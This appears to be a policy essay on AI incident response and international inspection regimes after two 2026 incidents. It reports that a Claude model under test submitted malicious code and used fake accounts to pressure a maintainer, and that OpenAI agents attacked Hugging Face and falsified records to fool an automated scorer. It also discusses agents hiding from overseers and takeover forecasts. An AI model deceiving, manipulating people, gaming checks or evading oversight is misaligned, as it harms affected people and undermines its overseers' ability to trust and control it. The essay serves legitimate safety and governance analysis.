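The other incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and safeguards against hacking were switched off. Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

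Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot. In AI policy, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger clear.

### What followed

The table lists the main responses of the next five months.

| Response | Binding? | International? | Can outsiders enter? | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
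| METR's investigation at OpenAI, July–August | No | No | For six days, by invitation | Yes |
| White House accord with six companies, September | No | No | Only auditors the companies hire | Not established |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No | Yes | No such right announced | Not established |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, October | Only by agreement with the company | No | Yes, on agreed terms | Not established |
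| Four outside assessors at OpenAI, November | Only by agreement with the company | No | Yes, within an agreed scope | Not established |

**METR's investigation.** Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and excluded both a later break-in to its own systems and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

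OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they found the falsified records only on their second-to-last day, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A two-day visit would probably have missed them. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

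According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for fuller access after serious incidents, so that investigators can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, went further and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept an investigation when an incident passes a set level of severity, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

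In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators at both companies have closer and more continuous access than the IAEA gets at most nuclear sites, but that access depends on the companies' consent, just as the Additional Protocol depended on Iran's.

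On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on safety standards for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies set deadlines. By the end of that month each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

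Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, whereas the IAEA chooses its inspectors for nuclear safeguards, although a state can reject individuals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangements for independent assessment a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

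The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On the day of the signing, however, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

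**The US–China dialogue.** After a summit in September, the United States announced AI talks with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This was the only international step of the five. Its closest precedent is the 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, which required governments to warn each other but did not provide for inspections. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

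Only METR's investigation clearly resulted from the July incidents. The main evidence linking the accord to them is its timing and content. It was signed five weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which still left some questions unanswered, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It also covers protections against unintended access to computer systems, a subject the attack had made topical. But the administration had already begun to act. Newsday reports that Trump had signed an order allowing the government to review the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agreed. The incidents may have added urgency to existing plans.

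Governments adopted two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but none in the five months after the Hugging Face attack. The difference is not surprising, since the attack did much less damage and no agency like the IAEA was ready to draft a treaty.

### Chatham House's plan

Several months before the incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues had argued that governments should prepare to use an AI crisis. They think binding agreements are almost impossible in normal conditions. The United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. A crisis might weaken this resistance until attention moves elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis and call their approach "explicitly second-best". They accept that crises have not reliably led to good rules, but argue that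 crises often lead to some rules and that preparation can make those rules better.

One recommendation is to draft treaties in advance. The example given is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full US-led draft existed for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, governments would settle a treaty's scope and main duties early and write the rest as separate modules, then choose the ones that suited the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", such as AI help in designing biological weapons, that would trigger particular procedures.

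Governments would pass domestic laws granting emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system and contact other governments. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers.

Wilkinson and colleagues would also give AI safety and security institutes a formal role in a crisis. These institutes already test models under agreements with companies, but most of them only advise governments. They would need more money. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than the largest companies spend in a week, by Chatham House's estimate. Allied institutes could form joint teams to diagnose an incident. Institutes with access to dangerous models also need strict controls of their own, since the July incident in Britain happened during an institute's test.

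Other recommendations include ways to shut down a model quickly and emergency contacts between governments, modelled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Smaller powers could host negotiations and provide neutral laboratories.

The plan is weakest on verification. Wilkinson and colleagues list access and verification among the things developers and regulators must provide, but they mostly describe stopgaps, such as watching a model's behaviour through its public interface. This could reveal a faulty product but not a secret training run. The plan would also let governments put off difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until they are ready to bring a treaty into force. That makes it easier to agree on a draft, but the hardest question in an inspection treaty has usually been how far inspectors can intrude on a country's sovereignty.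 A draft that leaves this question open would save less time than one that proposes an answer, as the IAEA staff's draft of the Additional Protocol did.

### What preparation could shorten

The Additional Protocol took six years, but about five of them passed before IAEA staff had a draft for governments to negotiate. If somebody had written a usable draft before 1991, it might have taken a year or two. The staff had drafted terms in advance for the small quantities reform of 2005, which took only four months.

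Some of those five years would have been hard to avoid. The agency was testing new methods, such as environmental sampling, and consulting governments about what they would accept. Engineers can test methods before a crisis, but governments are less likely to concede access that early, when they have little reason to.

Preparation also does not speed up what happens after approval, when states can take years to decide whether to join. Many still have not accepted the Additional Protocol. For an AI agreement, the decisions of two or three leading countries matter much more than the total number of members, so the delay could be shorter. But if one of those countries refused, the agreement might be useless.

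Even a year may be too long for AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could already complete some tasks that would take people weeks. In August 2026 Cotra thought it likely that within six months the leading agents would be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company.

Delay also makes hidden projects harder to find, because better methods reduce the number of chips they need. If the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite continues, a project that needs 10,000 chips when negotiations start will, six years later, need only

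10,000 / 3⁶ ≈ 14 chips

The draft treaty requires registration only for clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips, so after six years of negotiations the project would no longer be on the inspectors' list. If negotiations took one year, the project would still need about 3,300 chips. Finishing a treaty in one year instead of six could therefore determine whether the project is large enough for inspectors to find.

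### Agreeing on what counts as a warning

Preparation helps little if governments can't agree that a crisis has happened. By definition, a warning shot does limited damage, so some people may see it as a narrow escape and others as a bug that engineers can fix.

Readers of Cotra's account interpreted the attack in different ways. Cotra, who had spent days reading the agents' messages, considered it far more severe than any earlier publicly known case. One reader asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the test computers from the internet. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description of systems that were trying very hard to complete their tasks. These interpretations lead to different remedies. OpenAI can fix poor isolation alone, but if the problem is what training rewards, other companies probably have it too. A company also has an obvious interest in the narrower explanation,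 poor isolation.

Blame may be harder to assign than it was in July, when OpenAI had the transcripts and acknowledged what its agents had done. If a pandemic began with a pathogen designed with the help of AI, investigators would have to show that the pathogen came from a laboratory, a question still unsettled for Covid-19, and then that AI made an important difference. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to investigate such events jointly and announce their conclusions together. This could persuade allies, but an accused government would probably reject the findings, as Assad's government did over chemical attacks in Syria.

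Governments could reduce these arguments by deciding in advance which incidents require a response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria and three possible outcomes. An incident may need international coordination ("escalate"), call only for shared information or support ("alert"), or need no international response ("discard"). Applied to the Hugging Face attack, the criteria might give these answers:

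| Criterion | Question | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | Probably not |
| Immediate escalation | Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, loss of control |
| Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Possibly, with earlier cheating on tests |
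| Harm | Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | Not as far as is known |
| Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Apparently not |
| Permanence | Did it do lasting damage that affects other countries? | None known |
| Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that others may share? | Yes |

The outcome depends on the third row. If the attack counts as a loss of control, it needs immediate escalation, whatever harm it did. Otherwise it is a near miss and gets an alert. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. The one most like this attack, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, got only an alert. Vague definitions can therefore bring back the disagreement the criteria are meant to prevent, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

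The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was a case of military targeting, which the framework excluded because it follows existing exemptions. This gap matters for arms control because rival governments trust each other least on military uses of AI.

Existing laws would often apply later than these criteria. Gomez and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act mostly requires harm before a company has to report a serious incident. Under SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the weights could have been copied widely. The law doesn't require such harm when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The July agents might qualify because they falsified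 records, although they were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

Public health rules offer a better model. A government must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, even if no one has died. Similar rules for AI would make it harder to dismiss an early incident. But they would only require governments to report incidents, and would not give outside inspectors a right of entry.

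Some harms, such as the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, have no clear starting date. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, much as banks compare fraud losses with a tolerated level. This would also help when people get used to a danger because it grows through many small incidents, each only slightly worse than the last.

### Will there be another warning?

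An AI model may well attempt something harmful and fail publicly, because today's models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and companies replace them often. Some AI safety researchers used to expect no warning at all, because they thought a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. The July incidents are evidence against the strongest version of this view.

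Cotra nevertheless thinks the Hugging Face attack could be the last clear warning. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents might hide better, and companies might cover up what they find. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. It is hard to know how far such improvements would carry over to real use.

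Her forecast of what comes next is much less certain than her account of what happened. She judged that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating on tests that researchers had seen six months earlier, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. Governments can see the risk of waiting without accepting her forecast. They already have two documented incidents to base new rules on, and a later one may be harder to investigate or may cause irreversible damage.

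### A crisis can also speed up a race

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but Americans feared that they had fallen behind in rockets that could also carry nuclear weapons. The US government responded by creating NASA and a new military research agency, and by spending more on missiles and science education. The two countries did not begin inspecting each other's missiles until three decades later.

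A sudden Chinese or American lead in AI could have the same effect. So could an accident that showed what AI agents can do, because it would also show what a rival might gain from them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a side could gain by cheating, the more violations inspectors must detect just to keep a deal workable.

The type of crisis matters. Sputnik was a rival's success, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a failure of control that could happen to any developer. A government that fears losing control of its own systems has reason to slow down and to want its rival to slow down too. The Cuban missile crisis also frightened both sides, and the limited test ban followed within a year.

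The American response in 2026 combined safety measures with a push for speed. Trump had postponed signing his order on government reviews because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the September accord. He planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The incidents had not persuaded him to choose safety over speed, and he evidently thought he could have both.

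### Repairing only the last failure

Reforms after a crisis tend to address the most visible failure. After Chernobyl, for example, governments agreed to warn their neighbours of accidents but did not agree to let anyone inspect dangerous reactors.

The visible failure in July 2026 was that a company did not keep its test agents isolated. Better isolation and regular audits are sensible responses, although Axios reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Neither measure would help one government check whether another was secretly training a dangerous model.

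The modular treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues propose are a partial answer. Negotiators could adopt the module that fits the crisis and add others while attention lasts. But governments agree on a fix more easily when the problem is specific, and the IAEA's Committee 25 failed partly because its mandate was vague. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore have to connect general inspection rights to particular failures that other governments recognise. For example, the falsified records are a good argument for letting outside investigators examine the computers themselves, because the company's own logs may be wrong.

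### Inspection without enforcement

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an international inspectorate for AI would not be enough, even if a crisis led to one. He still supports creating one, and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He also expects advanced chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because one company, TSMC, makes most of them and another, ASML, supplies the essential machines.

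He bases his objection on Iran, which was bombed even though the IAEA had considerable access and credibility there and hardly anybody disputed its main conclusions. Inspectors can establish what a government has done, but they cannot make it comply or settle what other governments should do if it refuses.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and such a decision is harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. In AI, inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. It might be harder still to discover that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

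There might also be very little time to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or less, although others might take months. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has this problem, because a banned training run could finish before inspectors got in.

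Brundage's argument is a convincing warning against relying on inspectors alone, but Iran is not simply an example of inspection failing. He considers it plausible that the 2015 deal would have prevented the war if it had survived. Force was also a poor way to enforce inspection, since inspectors lost access after the bombing and other governments knew less than before.

With AI, countries may be able to build in enforcement before a violation occurs. Some researchers have proposed that each country hold a digital key to the other's AI chips, so that either could stop the chips from working after a violation. No such system exists on the scale a treaty would need, and each government would have to trust that the other could not use the key in an ordinary dispute. Without such a system, the main penalty for a violation might be damage to a country's reputation. Brundage also hopes that AI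 systems could do some of the auditing to keep up with fast changes. Both governments would have to trust these systems, and after July they have good reason to test them carefully.

### Deciding when limits end

Governments may accept strict limits on AI in a crisis and regret them later, particularly if AI could bring large economic gains. They are more likely to sign if they know how the limits could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and finds that none specifies what would fulfil its purpose and allow it to end. Most cover only what happens when a country wants to leave.

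Finke considers several ways to decide when countries may train larger models again, each with a drawback:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing for a rush of new projects.
- A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its verdict.
- A period without AI incidents is easy to understand but weak evidence, because smaller models may be safe when larger ones are not.

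The last condition would also create bad incentives. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Companies that wanted the limits to end would have a reason to hide incidents, which would make the inspectors' work harder.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years and immediately sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the remaining countries would have time to respond if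 an outsider started to catch up.

An agreement with a five-year term would force governments to return to questions they had postponed, which the 1963 test ban did not do. But an expiry date also lets any party end the agreement by refusing to renew it. Inspectors could then lose their access just as countries resumed the AI training they were there to check.
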